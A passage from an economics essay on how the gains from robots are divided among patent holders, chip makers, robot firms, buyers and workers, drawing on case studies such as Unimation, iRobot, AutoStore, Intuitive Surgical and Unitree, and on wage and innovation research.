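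A robot's controller is the computer that turns a program into currents for the motors. Large robot makers generally build their own. A factory that switches to another make may have to rewrite its programs and retrain its staff, so its current supplier can charge somewhat more than a newcomer could. Much of the controller's value is in software that competitors cannot easily reverse-engineer. But robot builders can use the Robot Operating System, a free set of shared software, for basic functions. Companies often cooperate on these functions and protect the features that distinguish their own products.

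Trade rules can also give a supplier control. According to Roland Berger, US rules on information technology threaten to exclude Chinese suppliers from 13 critical humanoid components, and such restrictions make critical components two to three times as expensive. The higher price may only cover the higher cost of making parts in the West, but anything above that cost is a rent that Western suppliers earn from trade rules rather than patents.

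### Why patent counts do not measure control

The large public count of robot patents is now more than a decade old. It comes from *Breakthrough Technologies* (Keisner, Raffo and Wunsch-Vincent, 2015), a WIPO working paper that used PATSTAT, a worldwide database of patent records. The paper counts first filings, meaning the first application for an invention anywhere, so an invention filed in ten countries counts once.

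Between 2000 and 2012, applicants from Japan, China, South Korea and the US each made more than 10,000 first patent filings for robots, and together they accounted for about 75% of the total. Germany followed with roughly 9,000 and France with more than 1,500. Among robot inventions that led to at least one granted patent, China's share rose from 2% in 2000 to 37% in 2011, while Japan's fell from 45% to 10%.

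| Company | First filings for robots, 1995 onwards |
|---|---|
| Toyota | 4,189 |
| Samsung | 3,085 |
| Honda | 2,231 |
| Nissan | 1,910 |
| Bosch | 1,710 |

Denso, Hitachi, Panasonic, Yaskawa and Sony complete the top ten patent holders. Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco are not on the list, although other companies depended on them for joints. FANUC, one of the largest robot makers, is not on it either. Toyota had the most patents, but they did not give it control over who could build a robot.

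In 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley reported 7,705 Chinese patent filings with the word "humanoid" in five years, against 1,561 American ones. This suggests that Chinese companies and universities are very active, but it does not show that they can charge anyone a royalty.

A patent's value, like the gripper's, depends on the alternatives, so a thousand patents that competitors can easily avoid may earn less than one they can't. Counts of filings also include rejected applications and expired patents. Most robot patents cover only a few countries. Keisner and colleagues found that applicants sought protection in Japan for about 39% of robot inventions, but for only 1.4% on average in low- and middle-income countries other than China. Manufacturers in those countries could lawfully copy most of the inventions for sale at home.

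Patent counts leave out what companies keep secret. Keisner and colleagues judged that technical complexity and secrecy were "potentially more important than patents" as ways to profit from robot inventions. Many companies believed that nobody could work out their manufacturing methods without watching them in use. Makers of a few very expensive robots, such as military ones, did not expect competitors to get hold of one to take apart. Some companies had also learned from the 1980s, when they paid for many patents that expired before the products reached the market. The patent on Musser's gear had also nearly expired before the gear reached the market.

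This finding rests on the views of lawyers, engineers and company patent directors, since nobody had surveyed robot companies on a large scale. The finding fits the history of the gear makers well. Keisner and colleagues also knew of no patent pools for robots and no patents essential to an industry standard. Few cases had reached the courts, and most involved iRobot, the maker of robot vacuum cleaners. So in 2015 there was little sign of the stacked royalties that Cournot's model predicts when many owners hold patents on one product. Keisner and colleagues warned, however, that disputes could multiply as robots became more valuable.

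### Chips and AI models

Nvidia designs the chips that developers use to train most large AI models, and sells smaller computers that go inside robots. Its quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion in November 2026, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), and its net income was $65.3 billion. By Mou's estimate, gear makers sold $878 million of precision gears for industrial robots in all of 2025, which is less than Nvidia's average daily revenue in that quarter.

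Robot makers' profit margins are closer to those of gear makers than to Nvidia's. When the Swiss company ABB agreed in 2025 to sell its robot division to the Japanese investor SoftBank, it reported that the division had 2024 revenue of $2.3 billion and an operating margin of 12.1%.

| Company | Period | Profit as a share of sales | Kind of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic Drive Systems | Year to March 2019 | 25% | Operating |
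| Harmonic Drive Systems | April to June 2026 | 11% | Operating |
| Nabtesco, robot-gear division | January to June 2026 | 11% | Operating |
| ABB, robot division | 2024 | 12% | Operating, before some write-offs |
| Leaderdrive | January to June 2026 | 20% | Net |
| Nvidia | Quarter reported in November 2026 | 56% | Net |

Net profit is normally the smaller of the two measures because it is calculated after tax, so the gap between Nvidia and the robot companies is probably wider than the table shows.

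Most of Nvidia's profit must be above an ordinary return on capital. At an ordinary return of 10% a year, a company would need about $2.6 trillion of capital to earn $65.3 billion a quarter. Nvidia uses far less, because it pays other companies to manufacture its chips. Its net income is also what remains after the cost of current research. Some of the profit rewards earlier research that might have failed, but that reward can hardly be more than a small part of the total.

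Nvidia's position rests on several advantages rather than any single patent. It leads in chip design and has secured a great deal of scarce manufacturing capacity. Programmers have also written software for its CUDA system since 2007, and much of that software needs changes before it will run well on a competitor's chips. These advantages have no expiry date, but Nvidia could still lose them. Harmonic Drive Systems also relied on a lead in skill, and its 25% margin disappeared once demand weakened and a competitor had learned to make the gear.

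For automation as a whole, the largest rents now seem to come from chips, but the evidence is much weaker for physical robots. Data centres supplied about 93% of Nvidia's revenue. The remaining 7%, about $8 billion, includes sales of chips for video games and cars. Some of the data-centre chips train models for robots, but most serve other kinds of AI. Nvidia's profit is therefore mainly a return from AI, and only a small part of it can come from machines that do physical work.

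The AI model could become the hardest part of a robot to copy. Usually, one model interprets the camera images and plans the task, and a second layer turns the plan into motor commands. Developers can train a chatbot on text from the internet, but a robot model needs records that pair a machine's sensor readings with its motor movements. Hardly any such records are public. Roland Berger reports that the leading humanoid makers collect their own and keep them private, and that the cost of the hardware used for training also keeps newcomers out.

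A company with many robots at work could collect more data, build a better model and so sell more robots. Its lead would then grow as its robots were used, whereas a patent holder's advantage ends on a fixed date. But competitors can also get training data from simulations or from robots that people operate by remote control. Nvidia also gives away a robot model, GR00T, which helps it sell chips. No large profit from robot models has appeared so far. Factories built more than 10,000 humanoids in 2025, yet Roland Berger still describes the market as at the prototype stage, with deployments "in dozens rather than thousands".

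## What did strong robot patents earn for the firms that held them?

Unimation, the first company to make industrial robots, looks like the best test of whether a strong robot patent makes its owner rich, because its patent covered the programmable arm itself. The gripper in the earlier examples was only one part of a robot.

### Unimation and the programmable arm

The American engineer George Devol applied for the patent in December 1954, and the US patent office granted it in June 1961. It covered a machine that moves objects by repeating movements a person has taught it. Car makers had a clear use for such a machine in spot welding. Kawasaki Robotics (2018) explains in a history of its own business that a car needed about 4,000 spot welds. Special-purpose machines made about 70% of them and workers made the rest, but changing the car model meant modifying or replacing the machines at great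 expense.

Devol and the entrepreneur Joseph Engelberger founded Unimation to make the robot, and General Motors received the first one in 1961. Unimation began full production only in 1966 and made its first profit in 1975, according to History of Information's *George Devol Invents Unimate, the First Industrial Robot*, which takes these dates from Wikipedia. Unimation therefore had about three profitable years before the patent expired in June 1978. Under today's rule of 20 years from filing, the patent would have expired in December 1974, before Unimation made any profit.

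Outside America, Unimation's policy was to let a capable local company make and sell its robots. Engelberger lectured to about 700 executives in Tokyo in 1966, while similar talks in America drew only a handful of people. Unimation then listed seven possible Japanese partners, mostly electrical manufacturers. Kawasaki Aircraft was not on the list, but its managers flew to America and persuaded Unimation to include it. Kawasaki made pumps for spinning synthetic fibre that were accurate to within thousandths of a millimetre, and the hydraulic valves in Unimation's robots needed the same precision.

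Kawasaki and Unimation signed the licence in October 1968. Kawasaki sent three engineers to Unimation to learn how to make the robot, and finished the first Japanese-made one in May 1969. The robot cost ¥12 million, about 33 years of a new graduate's starting pay. Sales grew from 1972, after Japanese wages had risen quickly.

Kawasaki therefore bought skill as well as permission, and it kept the skill after the patent expired. It began making an electric robot in 1981 and ended the partnership in 1986, according to Kawasaki Robotics. Keisner and colleagues report that by the late 1980s Japan led the world in making and using industrial robots. They name Fanuc, Matsushita, Mitsubishi and Honda as the leaders, but not Kawasaki, the licensee, so the licence can explain only part of Japan's lead. The companies now called ABB and KUKA had also introduced robots in 1973 in Europe, where a US patent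 did not apply.

Westinghouse bought Unimation in the early 1980s, for $107 million according to Best Engineering Channel's *Inventions History Machines*, a weak source. Devol's patent had already expired, so Westinghouse was paying for other things. One was probably the electric arm that Unimation had acquired in 1977 by buying Vicarm, a small company founded by the arm's inventor.

### Patents that expired before the products arrived

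Unimation at least sold its robot while the patent was in force. First patent filings for robots roughly quadrupled during the 1980s, and their share of all patent filings rose from 0.13% in 1980 to 0.53% in 1993. Keisner and colleagues found that companies brought few of these inventions to market quickly, so many of the patents expired before they could earn anything.

Lawsuits were also rare, and most involved iRobot. Keisner and colleagues found only one recent case that had reached a final judgment and an appeal. In that case, InTouch Health, which made robots that let doctors see hospital patients by video, sued VGo, which sold a much cheaper robot. The jury found that VGo had not infringed the patents and that the patents were invalid. The appeal court upheld the first finding but reversed the second.

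Robot patents may have had an effect even though lawsuits were rare. A company that reads a competitor's patent may decide not to enter the market, or may pay for a licence without telling anyone. But if many robot patents had been both valuable and hard to avoid, more owners would probably have sued.

### iRobot

iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, used its patents mainly to keep similar products off the market. In 2005, it sued the Canadian company Koolatron over a robot vacuum. Koolatron soon settled, accepted that the patents were valid and agreed not to sell its vacuum in the US.

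Two years later, a former iRobot employee's company, Robotic FX, won a large government contract for military robots by bidding slightly less than iRobot. iRobot sued over patents and trade secrets. Under the settlement, Robotic FX went out of business and its founder agreed to leave the industry for five years. iRobot got the contract. In 2013, iRobot obtained a German injunction against Shenzhen Silver Star, a Chinese manufacturer, and customs officers seized Silver Star's vacuums from a trade show in Berlin.

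iRobot brought more cases in the US from 2017 and won some of them. Its sales passed $1.5 billion in 2021, then fell by more than half in three years. Amazon agreed to buy the company in 2022 but gave up in January 2024 because European regulators objected. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, under a plan that gave ownership to Picea, the Chinese company that made its vacuums and had become its main creditor.

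The lawsuits were effective against companies whose products closely resembled iRobot's. They were much less effective against Roborock, Ecovacs and other Chinese makers, whose vacuums mapped rooms with a laser while iRobot relied for years on cameras. Laser mapping gave these competitors another way to do the same job, and many customers came to prefer it.

Patents from before the Roomba's launch in 2002 would have expired by about 2022, just as sales began to fall, so their expiry may have contributed to the decline. But the models that took iRobot's customers were not copies of the 2002 design. Households can also switch brands easily because they need no training and own little equipment that fits only a Roomba.

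### AutoStore against Ocado

AutoStore, a Norwegian company, sells a warehouse system without aisles. Robots drive along a grid of rails above tall stacks of bins and lift out the required bins. The system has been in commercial use since 2005. The first robots held the bin under an overhanging arm, which made them less stable and blocked the neighbouring stack. AutoStore later patented a robot that carries the bin in a cavity in the middle of its body.

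Ocado, a British online grocer that also sells warehouse technology, bought an AutoStore system in 2012 and then developed its own. AutoStore sued Ocado in October 2020 and asserted six patents in Britain. The European Patent Office invalidated two of them and AutoStore withdrew two more before the hearing, according to the trade publication The Robot Report.

The last two patents failed in the High Court of Justice's *Autostore Technology AS v Ocado Group PLC & Ors* (2023). In July 2010, AutoStore had emailed details of the design to a Russian company working with it on a project for Russia's central bank. The judge found that the Russian company had no duty to keep the details confidential, so the invention was no longer new when AutoStore applied for its patents more than two years later. The judge did not think the idea was obvious from the only earlier document Ocado cited against it,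 so AutoStore seems to have lost protection for a real invention through a careless email. Ocado's working robots would not have infringed the two patents even if they had been valid.

AutoStore also failed in the United States, where the International Trade Commission can ban imports that infringe patents. The Commission's *Certain Automated Storage and Retrieval Systems, Robots, and Components Thereof* (2022) concluded that Ocado's robots infringed three AutoStore patents, but that these were invalid because they did not describe the invention fully enough. It also concluded that Ocado had not infringed a fourth. Other owners of warehouse patents have done better. The Commission's *Certain Automated Put Walls and Automated Storage and Retrieval Systems* ended with an import ban on machines that sort goods into orders.

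Ocado had brought its own claims, and the two companies settled all their litigation in July 2023. AutoStore, which had sued first, agreed to pay Ocado £200 million in 24 monthly instalments. According to Ocado Group's *Ocado and AutoStore settle all Litigation* (2023), each company may use the technology in the other's pre-2020 patents and keep selling its existing products. AutoStore may not make a robot that occupies a single grid space where Ocado has patented that design.

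The payment was worth about $255 million, more than AutoStore's operating profit for 2024. The table uses figures from AutoStore's *2025 Annual Report*. Gross margin is the share of sales left after subtracting the direct cost of the product, but not the costs of research, marketing and administration.

| Year | Sales | Gross margin | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $646 million | 68% | −$14 million |
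| 2024 | $601 million | 73% | $223 million |
| 2025 | $539 million | 72% | $140 million |

The settlement with Ocado caused AutoStore's loss in 2023. AutoStore's gross margin rose once Ocado was free to compete, whereas it should have fallen if the disputed patents had been keeping its prices high. AutoStore (2026) reported that sales in the first quarter of 2026 were 93% higher than a year earlier and that the gross margin was still 72.7%. By then, any patents on the original 2005 system would have expired as well.

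The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Ocado competed in only a small part of the market. It had designed its system for groceries, and grocery and food companies accounted for just 7% of AutoStore's sales in 2025. AutoStore's other patents may also keep out companies that have never tried to enter.

### Intuitive Surgical

Intuitive Surgical, founded in 1995, makes the da Vinci, a set of robotic arms that a surgeon controls from a console. Computer Motion sold a competing robot, and the two companies sued each other over patents. They ended the lawsuits by merging in 2003. A merger can lower prices if a product needs both companies' patents, as in Cournot's example of copper and zinc, but this one also combined two competitors, leaving hospitals with one supplier instead of two.

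Patents from Intuitive's first five years would have expired by about 2020. Lumenci, a company that sells patent analysis, counts 681 Intuitive patents that have run their full term, but also 5,145 that are still in force. The sales and cost figures in edgar.tools' *Intuitive Surgical Inc*, which come from company filings, give these gross margins:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
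| Sales ($ billion) | 5.7 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 10.1 |
| Gross margin | 69% | 67% | 66% | 67% | 66% |

The margin may have been higher when the first patents were in force, but their expiry clearly did not bring prices down to cost, although it would have done so for the gripper.

Most of Intuitive's income comes after it installs a robot. Hospitals have to keep buying instruments that fit the arms, and many also pay for leases and servicing. In 2025, instruments and accessories brought in about $6.02 billion, 60% of total sales, according to Intuitive Surgical's *Intuitive Announces Preliminary Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results*. That is roughly $1,900 for each of the year's 3.15 million or so operations. Recurring sales, which include leases and servicing as well as instruments, made up 81% of the total in the last quarter.

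MarketBeat's *Intuitive Surgical Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* reports that Intuitive's operating profit in the same quarter was 37% of sales, by a measure that leaves out some costs. That is about $1.06 billion. To earn that much each quarter at an ordinary return of 10% a year, Intuitive would need about $42 billion of capital, far more than it has. Some of the profit above an ordinary return is a reward for early research that might have failed, but most of it is probably rent.

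A lawsuit over the instruments may show how much of this rent depends on hospitals having no other supplier. Each instrument has a counter that stops it from working after a set number of operations. Surgical Instrument Service (SIS), a repair company, wanted to restore used instruments and return them to hospitals for less than the price of new ones, and it sued Intuitive in 2021. According to Intuitive's lawyers at Paul, Weiss, in *Intuitive Surgical Wins High-Stakes Antitrust Trial Regarding da Vinci Surgical System*, SIS accused Intuitive of illegally making hospitals buy its instruments if they wanted the robot and its servicing.

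The trial judge ruled for Intuitive in January 2025, before the jury could decide. The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, supported the appeal by SIS, the repair company. In August 2026 the appeal court reversed the ruling because the trial judge had wrongly held SIS to special tests for markets for a single brand's parts, according to Daily Journal's *Intuitive Surgical rival wins new trial on monopoly claims* (2026). A new trial will have to decide whether Intuitive broke the law. Intuitive also faces a separate antitrust suit by health providers.

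Large competitors have been slow to enter the market. The medical device company Medtronic obtained US clearance for its Hugo robot only in December 2025, 25 years after the da Vinci. BioWorld's *Articles Tagged with "Intuitive Surgical Inc"* still described the da Vinci as dominant. Intuitive's sales in the first quarter of 2026 were 23% higher than a year earlier. The company has warned of growing competition in China but expects an adjusted gross margin of 67% to 68% for 2026.

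### Where the lasting profit came from

| Company | How it used its patents | What it earned | After rivals or expiry arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unimation | Made robots and licensed Kawasaki | First profit in 1975 | Patent expired in 1978, and Japanese makers led within about ten years |
| iRobot | Sued makers of similar robots | Sales above $1.5 billion in 2021 | Bankruptcy in 2025 |
| AutoStore | Sued a former customer | Gross margin of 72% in 2025 | Paid £200 million but kept its margin |
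| Intuitive Surgical | Merged with the rival it was suing | Gross margin of 66% in 2025 | Margin about three points lower than in 2021 |

Intuitive Surgical and AutoStore, the two companies that are still very profitable, have customers who would find it expensive to switch. A hospital that replaced its da Vinci would have to retrain surgeons and nurses and buy new instruments. It would also be replacing a robot that, by Intuitive's count, has more than 43,000 published medical articles about it with one that has been studied much less. Any new competitor needs clearance from the regulator before it can sell a surgical robot. AutoStore's customers have built their warehouses around its grid and can add robots and bins to it when they need more capacity.

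Keisner, Raffo and Wunsch-Vincent (2016) reached a similar conclusion about the industry as a whole. They described being first to market, good after-sales service, reputation and brand as critical to the success of earlier robots. They also thought patents were useful, especially for inventions that a competitor could copy by taking a robot apart.

Intuitive had patents, and after 2003 no close rival, while it was placing its first few thousand robots and training surgeons to use them. If the patents kept competitors out for long enough, some of today's profit comes from them indirectly, even though the oldest have expired. Testing this would require a similar company that had the same head start but no patents, and there isn't one.

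Four companies are also too few to show what a typical robot patent earns. These four are well known because they founded an industry, grew large or fought in court. Companies that failed with a good patent, or that quietly collect royalties, are much harder to find. For Unimation, even the size of the Japanese royalties is unclear.

### The lawsuits of 2025 and 2026

Several more robot companies have gone to court since Keisner and colleagues wrote in 2015. The largest recent case concerns cobots, robot arms designed to work next to people. In August 2026, Teradyne Robotics, which owns the cobot maker Universal Robots, sued the German branch of JAKA, a Chinese competitor, at Europe's Unified Patent Court. A single ruling could apply in 17 EU countries, and the case also covers Britain and Spain, according to Evertiq's *Universal Robots owner sues Chinese cobot maker JAKA for patent infringement*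 (2026).

JAKA denies copying. In a statement quoted in *JAKA hits Teradyne Robotics back over patent dispute* (Crowe, 2026), the company says it has more than 300 patents of its own and that two outside reviews found no problem before it entered Europe. It has asked a court to stop Teradyne's public statements, which it says are meant to make customers uncertain. If customers hesitate, Teradyne could benefit from the lawsuit even if it loses.

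Other recent patent suits have been weaker. Optimum Vector Dynamics sued SharkNinja in January 2026 over robot vacuums that map rooms. A US court dismissed the case in July because the invention was not eligible for a patent, according to Knobbe Martens (2026), the law firm that defended SharkNinja. Perrone Robotics sued Tesla in November 2025, alleging that Tesla's self-driving software uses Perrone's patented system for controlling many kinds of robots.

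Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids and robot dogs, faced its first patent suit in 2025, while it was preparing to go public. The plaintiff, Luweimei, sells household chemicals and had obtained a patent on an "electronic dog" five days before it sued. It first asked for 500 yuan, raised the claim to 80 million yuan on appeal, and then went back to 500. China's patent authority invalidated the patent. The Supreme People's Court then ordered Luweimei to pay 80,000 yuan towards Unitree's legal costs, according to GreyB's *China's Top Court Finds Patent Lawsuits Against Unitree Robotics Malicious* (2026). The case looks like a failed attempt at rent-seeking, since Luweimei had contributed nothing to Unitree's robots.

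None of these patent suits is about a humanoid, and some other robot disputes do not involve patents. Earlier in 2026, Teradyne used copyright law against another Chinese cobot maker, Elite Robots. A German court ordered Elite's local branch to withdraw copied software, as Machine Design's *A Legal Bombshell Dropped at Hannover Messe* (2026) reports.

In June 2025, Tesla sued under trade secret law over robotic hands, naming a former engineer on its Optimus humanoid and the engineer's new company, Proception. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla accused the engineer of exploiting its investments and inventions for commercial gain. A trade secret gives Tesla narrower protection than a patent would, because Tesla can act against someone who took its information but not against a competitor that develops the same hand independently.

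## How much of the gain from a robot reaches buyers and workers?

Intuitive Surgical and AutoStore have kept high margins for years, but most firms that install a new machine cannot stop their competitors from installing one too. In the earlier example, competition then passes the whole $40 saving to buyers, who spend it on other things and so create work elsewhere. The economist Alan Manning argues in *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology* that past predictions of disaster were wrong because they counted the workers machines displaced but missed this new work, which was mostly scattered across existing occupations.

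### How much innovators keep

The best-known estimate supporting this view comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who calculated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations since the Second World War. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, explains the method.

Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on investment and risk. In the model, these profits depend on how fast innovation raises productivity, what fraction of the benefit innovators capture in the first year, and how quickly their profits then shrink as patents expire, competitors copy the innovation and better products appear. For US businesses outside farming, Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured 7% of the benefit in the first year and that these profits then shrank by 20% a year.

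For a robot that saves $40 a task, these figures would give the innovator $2.80 a task in the first year, $2.24 in the second and $1.79 in the third, while the saving stays at $40 a task. If we discount future money by about 9% a year, the innovator's income is worth 2.2% of the total saving.

The estimate fits the low profits of the period. US non-financial corporations earned an average after-tax rate of profit of 5.9% over about 40 years, close to their cost of capital. If innovators had kept a large part of the gains from technology, profits should have been much higher. Nordhaus estimated that innovation contributed only 0.19 percentage points to the yearly return on capital.

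However, 2.2% is an average over very different cases. Nobody owns the knowledge behind better weather forecasts, so the public gets the benefits. Drug companies with strong patents may keep a large fraction of the benefits of their drugs, and a company with a patent on a gripper that every robot needs would be in a similar position.

The figure also leaves out income that only pays for research, which may be much larger. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) found that the benefits of innovation are many times its cost, even under conservative assumptions. *Fact of the Week* (2021), from the Washington think tank ITIF, gives the result as $5 of benefit for each dollar of research. If innovators on average only recover their costs, they receive 20% of the benefit, and none of it is rent. The two estimates are compatible because innovators could receive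 a fifth of the benefit and still keep very little beyond their costs.

Nordhaus's data end in 2001, and the estimate looks less reliable for today's largest technology companies. In an example based on the internet boom, he supposed that productivity growth in computers, software and telecommunications tripled. He calculated that entrepreneurs could capture about $400 billion of the benefit, far less than the $6 trillion that share prices seemed to imply. He suspected that profits in these industries were especially hard to protect because new competitors could enter easily. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia alone would earn $400 billion in about a year and a half, before adjusting for inflation.

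### What buyers pay for robots

The price of robots is a more direct test. Industrial robots, as Freeman noted, became about four-fifths cheaper between 1990 and 2005 after adjusting for quality. Humanoid prices have recently fallen even faster, though the available figures do not adjust for quality. China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) gives these averages from Unitree's prospectus:

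| Yuan per humanoid | 2023 | 2024 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average selling price | 593,000 | 260,000 | 167,000 |
| Average production cost | 73,200 | Not given | 62,200 |
| Price minus production cost | 519,800 | Not given | 104,800 |

The price fell by 426,000 yuan, while the production cost fell by only 11,000. Nearly all of the price cut therefore came out of Unitree's margin, as we would expect if competition were passing the gains to buyers.

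But the 2023 column is very weak evidence. Gasgoo's *Making 200,000 Yuan on a Single Winning Lot?* (2026) reports that Unitree's humanoids brought in 2.97 million yuan that year, equivalent to five robots at the average price. Starting the comparison in 2024 is safer because Unitree sold about 400 humanoids that year. The average price fell by 36% between 2024 and the first nine months of 2025, perhaps partly because Unitree sold more of its cheaper models.

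Unitree has also remained very profitable. Its gross margin on all products rose from 44% in 2022 to 59% in the first nine months of 2025, according to National Business Daily's *宇树宣布大降价* (2026). Gasgoo puts its 2025 profit, excluding one-off items, at nearly 600 million yuan, or about 35% of its 1.7 billion yuan revenue. By comparison, ABB's robot division had an operating margin of 12%. Buyers pay far less than they did, but Unitree still makes a substantial profit. The company says it develops and makes more than 90% of its core components, which leaves little for outside suppliers of gears and motors.

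Prices continued to fall in 2026. In June, Unitree cut the starting price of its R1 humanoid from 39,900 yuan to 29,900 (about $4,350), according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). Noetix, another Chinese company, sells its Bumi humanoid for 9,998 yuan (about $1,500). Robots for industry cost more. Astribot's T1 starts at 89,900 yuan, and Leju's Kuavo series sold for an average of 308,100 yuan in 2025, nearly 26% less than in 2024. TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026) reports that by August, the manufacturer EngineAI said a general-purpose humanoid able to do practical tasks cost less than 100,000 yuan.

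A cheaper robot does not always make work cheaper. Unitree cut the price of its R1 to attract developers and schools, but the robot is 1.23 metres tall and weighs about 27 kilograms, so a factory that needs a robot to lift boxes gains little from the price cut. But newer humanoids can do things that the 2023 models could not, so average prices may understate the improvement in value for buyers.

Baker claims that without patents robots would be as cheap as washing machines. Some humanoids already cost about as much as an expensive washing machine, although patents on robots are still in force. But Baker meant a robot that does housework, and the claim remains untested for that kind of robot.

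### When wages have to rise

Lower prices do little to help workers whose pay falls by more than prices do. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) conclude from mathematical models that this cannot happen to workers as a whole if markets are competitive, investors will finance any number of machines at an unchanged return, and machines do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. *An old result on automation and wages* (2019), a post on the economics blog Digitopoly, traces the central result to Herbert Simon's 1965 argument that the gains go to whatever is hardest to supply more of.

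Suppose an economy makes a single product, which people can either consume or use as equipment. A batch worth $100 takes two hours of work and equipment that costs $50 to use, including the ordinary return to its owner. Competition leaves no pure profit, so workers earn the remaining $50, or $25 an hour.

Someone now invents a method that takes only one hour of work, with equipment that costs $60. At the old wage a batch costs $85, so a firm that uses the new method makes $15 in pure profit. Firms expand to earn more of it and compete for workers, who are in limited supply. The wage rises to $40 an hour, which eliminates the profit. Labour's share of output has fallen from 50% to 40%, but each worker earns 60% more.

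The wage rises even though the invention halves the labor needed for each batch. Investors supply the extra equipment at the usual return, so the whole gain goes to workers, as Simon argued.

Caselli and Manning extend this to an economy with many kinds of goods and workers. If equipment does not become more expensive relative to consumer goods, better technology raises the average real wage. Most data show equipment getting relatively cheaper, and falling robot prices fit that pattern. Even if equipment becomes relatively more expensive, at least one kind of worker must gain. If people can move freely between occupations, all workers gain, because no occupation's pay can stay below the others' for long.

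But the average may hide serious losses. Caselli and Manning allow that most workers could lose, and that some might be unable to find an employer at any wage. They also compare economies that have finished adjusting to a technology, so their results do not cover the earnings a welder loses in the years before finding other work. Manning thinks that people do move between occupations in the long run, because employment in US occupations changed greatly between 1980 and 2012 while relative wages changed only modestly.

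Evidence from industrial robots is broadly consistent with the theory. Robohub's *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment* (2015) describes a study of 14 industries in 17 developed countries between 1993 and 2007. The study found that robots raised productivity and wages without significantly changing total hours worked, but that they might threaten low- and middle-skilled workers.

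The result depends heavily on its assumptions, as the example shows when we change one of them at a time:

| Change to the example | Hourly wage with the new method | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $40 | Workers |
| A patent owner charges a royalty of $15 a batch | $25 | Patent owner |
| Firms stop competing and keep $15 a batch | $25 | Firms' shareholders |
| A scarce material adds $15 a batch | $25 | Owners of the material |
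| Investors want more, so equipment costs a third more to use | $20 | Owners of capital |

Baker and Krugman reject the assumption of competition, Baker because of patents and Krugman because of monopoly. Caselli and Manning accept that wages can fall if new technology raises markups, the ratio of prices to the cost of making one more unit. An existing markup that stays constant does not overturn their result, so critics have to show that automation weakens competition. Manning considers this a real danger and also worries about "the increasing privatization of knowledge", which is close to Baker's complaint about patents.

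Freeman questions whether labour will stay scarce once robots can do everything that people can. In that extreme case, wages fall to zero in Caselli and Manning's model, and so do prices if competition is perfect. They call this "total abundance", but their model does not describe how an economy would get there. In the meantime, people who own no robots could be in trouble.

The economists Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo reject the idea that the return on capital stays unchanged. In a comment on the Digitopoly post, Moll says their model overturns the result by assuming that investors supply more capital only if they earn a higher return.

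### Could landowners take the gains?

If robots do most of the work and competition limits their owners to an ordinary return, the gains may go to whoever owns something else that is scarce. *Land and Labor in a World of Robots*, an essay on the website Progress.org, argues that the gains would go to landowners. The owners of robot firms would profit at first, but once patents expired, landowners would collect the surplus as rent. Firms would pay more for the best locations because robots would earn more there. If transport became so cheap that location no longer mattered, the surplus would go to the owners of mines and oilfields instead. The essay proposes sharing the rent of land equally among everyone.

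Caselli and Manning accept this logic and give the example of a rare earth that robots might need, whose owners, rather than workers, could then receive the benefits. China's dominance in rare-earth magnets shows that such a bottleneck is possible.

But as long as people are scarce, part of the gain should go to wages. The essay gives no measurements, so it cannot show how much would go to land. The argument also doesn't fit Nvidia, whose advantages have little to do with land.

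### What employees receive from a patent

Some of the income from a patent may go to the owner's employees as higher pay. In *Who Profits from Patents?* (2019), Kline, Petkova and colleagues measured this share by linking US patent applications to the tax records of firms and their workers.

Successful firms may be better at getting patents and may also pay more, so simply comparing firms with and without patents would be misleading. Kline and colleagues instead studied 9,732 small firms applying for their first patent. Within each field of technology and application year, they compared firms whose applications the patent office allowed at its first decision with firms whose applications it rejected. The two groups had followed similar trends before the decision. Within a field and year, the firms' size, productivity and pay did not help predict the result, so the decision was close to random.

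Most patents are worth little, so Kline and colleagues needed to identify the valuable ones in advance. Other researchers had measured how much listed companies' share prices rose when the companies received patents. Kline and colleagues used those results to predict the value of each application from features such as the firm's revenue and the number of countries where it had applied. For the four-fifths of applications with the lowest predicted values, a favourable decision had no detectable effect on profits or pay.

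For the top fifth, it raised the firm's surplus (wages plus profit before interest, tax and depreciation) by about $12,400 per worker a year. Average pay rose by about $3,700, so workers received roughly 30 cents of each extra dollar of surplus.

The gains were very unequal. Employees who had been at the firm since the year of the patent application earned about $7,800 a year more. Their pay rose by 61 cents for each extra dollar of surplus per worker, or 48 cents if inventors are excluded. Starting pay for new employees did not rise. Equitable Growth's *Who profits from patents within firms and among firms?*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that the top quarter of earners gained about $8,000 a year and the rest gained nothing. Men's earnings rose by about 10%, while women's did not change.

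Kline and colleagues say firms share the income with the people they most need to keep, because replacing an experienced employee costs about a new employee's annual pay by their estimate. If the same shares applied to the gripper company, about $12 of each $40 royalty would go to its employees, mostly senior ones. Part of the other $28 would have to cover the cost of the firm's equipment, so not all of it would be pure profit.

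It is uncertain whether large companies share as much. The typical firm in the study had 17 employees, and Kline and colleagues left out firms with more than $100 million in revenue. The data also exclude people outside the firm, such as warehouse workers whom a patented gripper might displace.

### The extra pay that workers lose

Workers can also earn rents without a patent, and automation can take these away. A union contract, or a firm's wish to keep staff loyal, may raise a worker's pay above what they could earn in their next-best job. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, reject the assumption that labour markets are competitive and argue that firms have the most reason to automate jobs that pay such rents.

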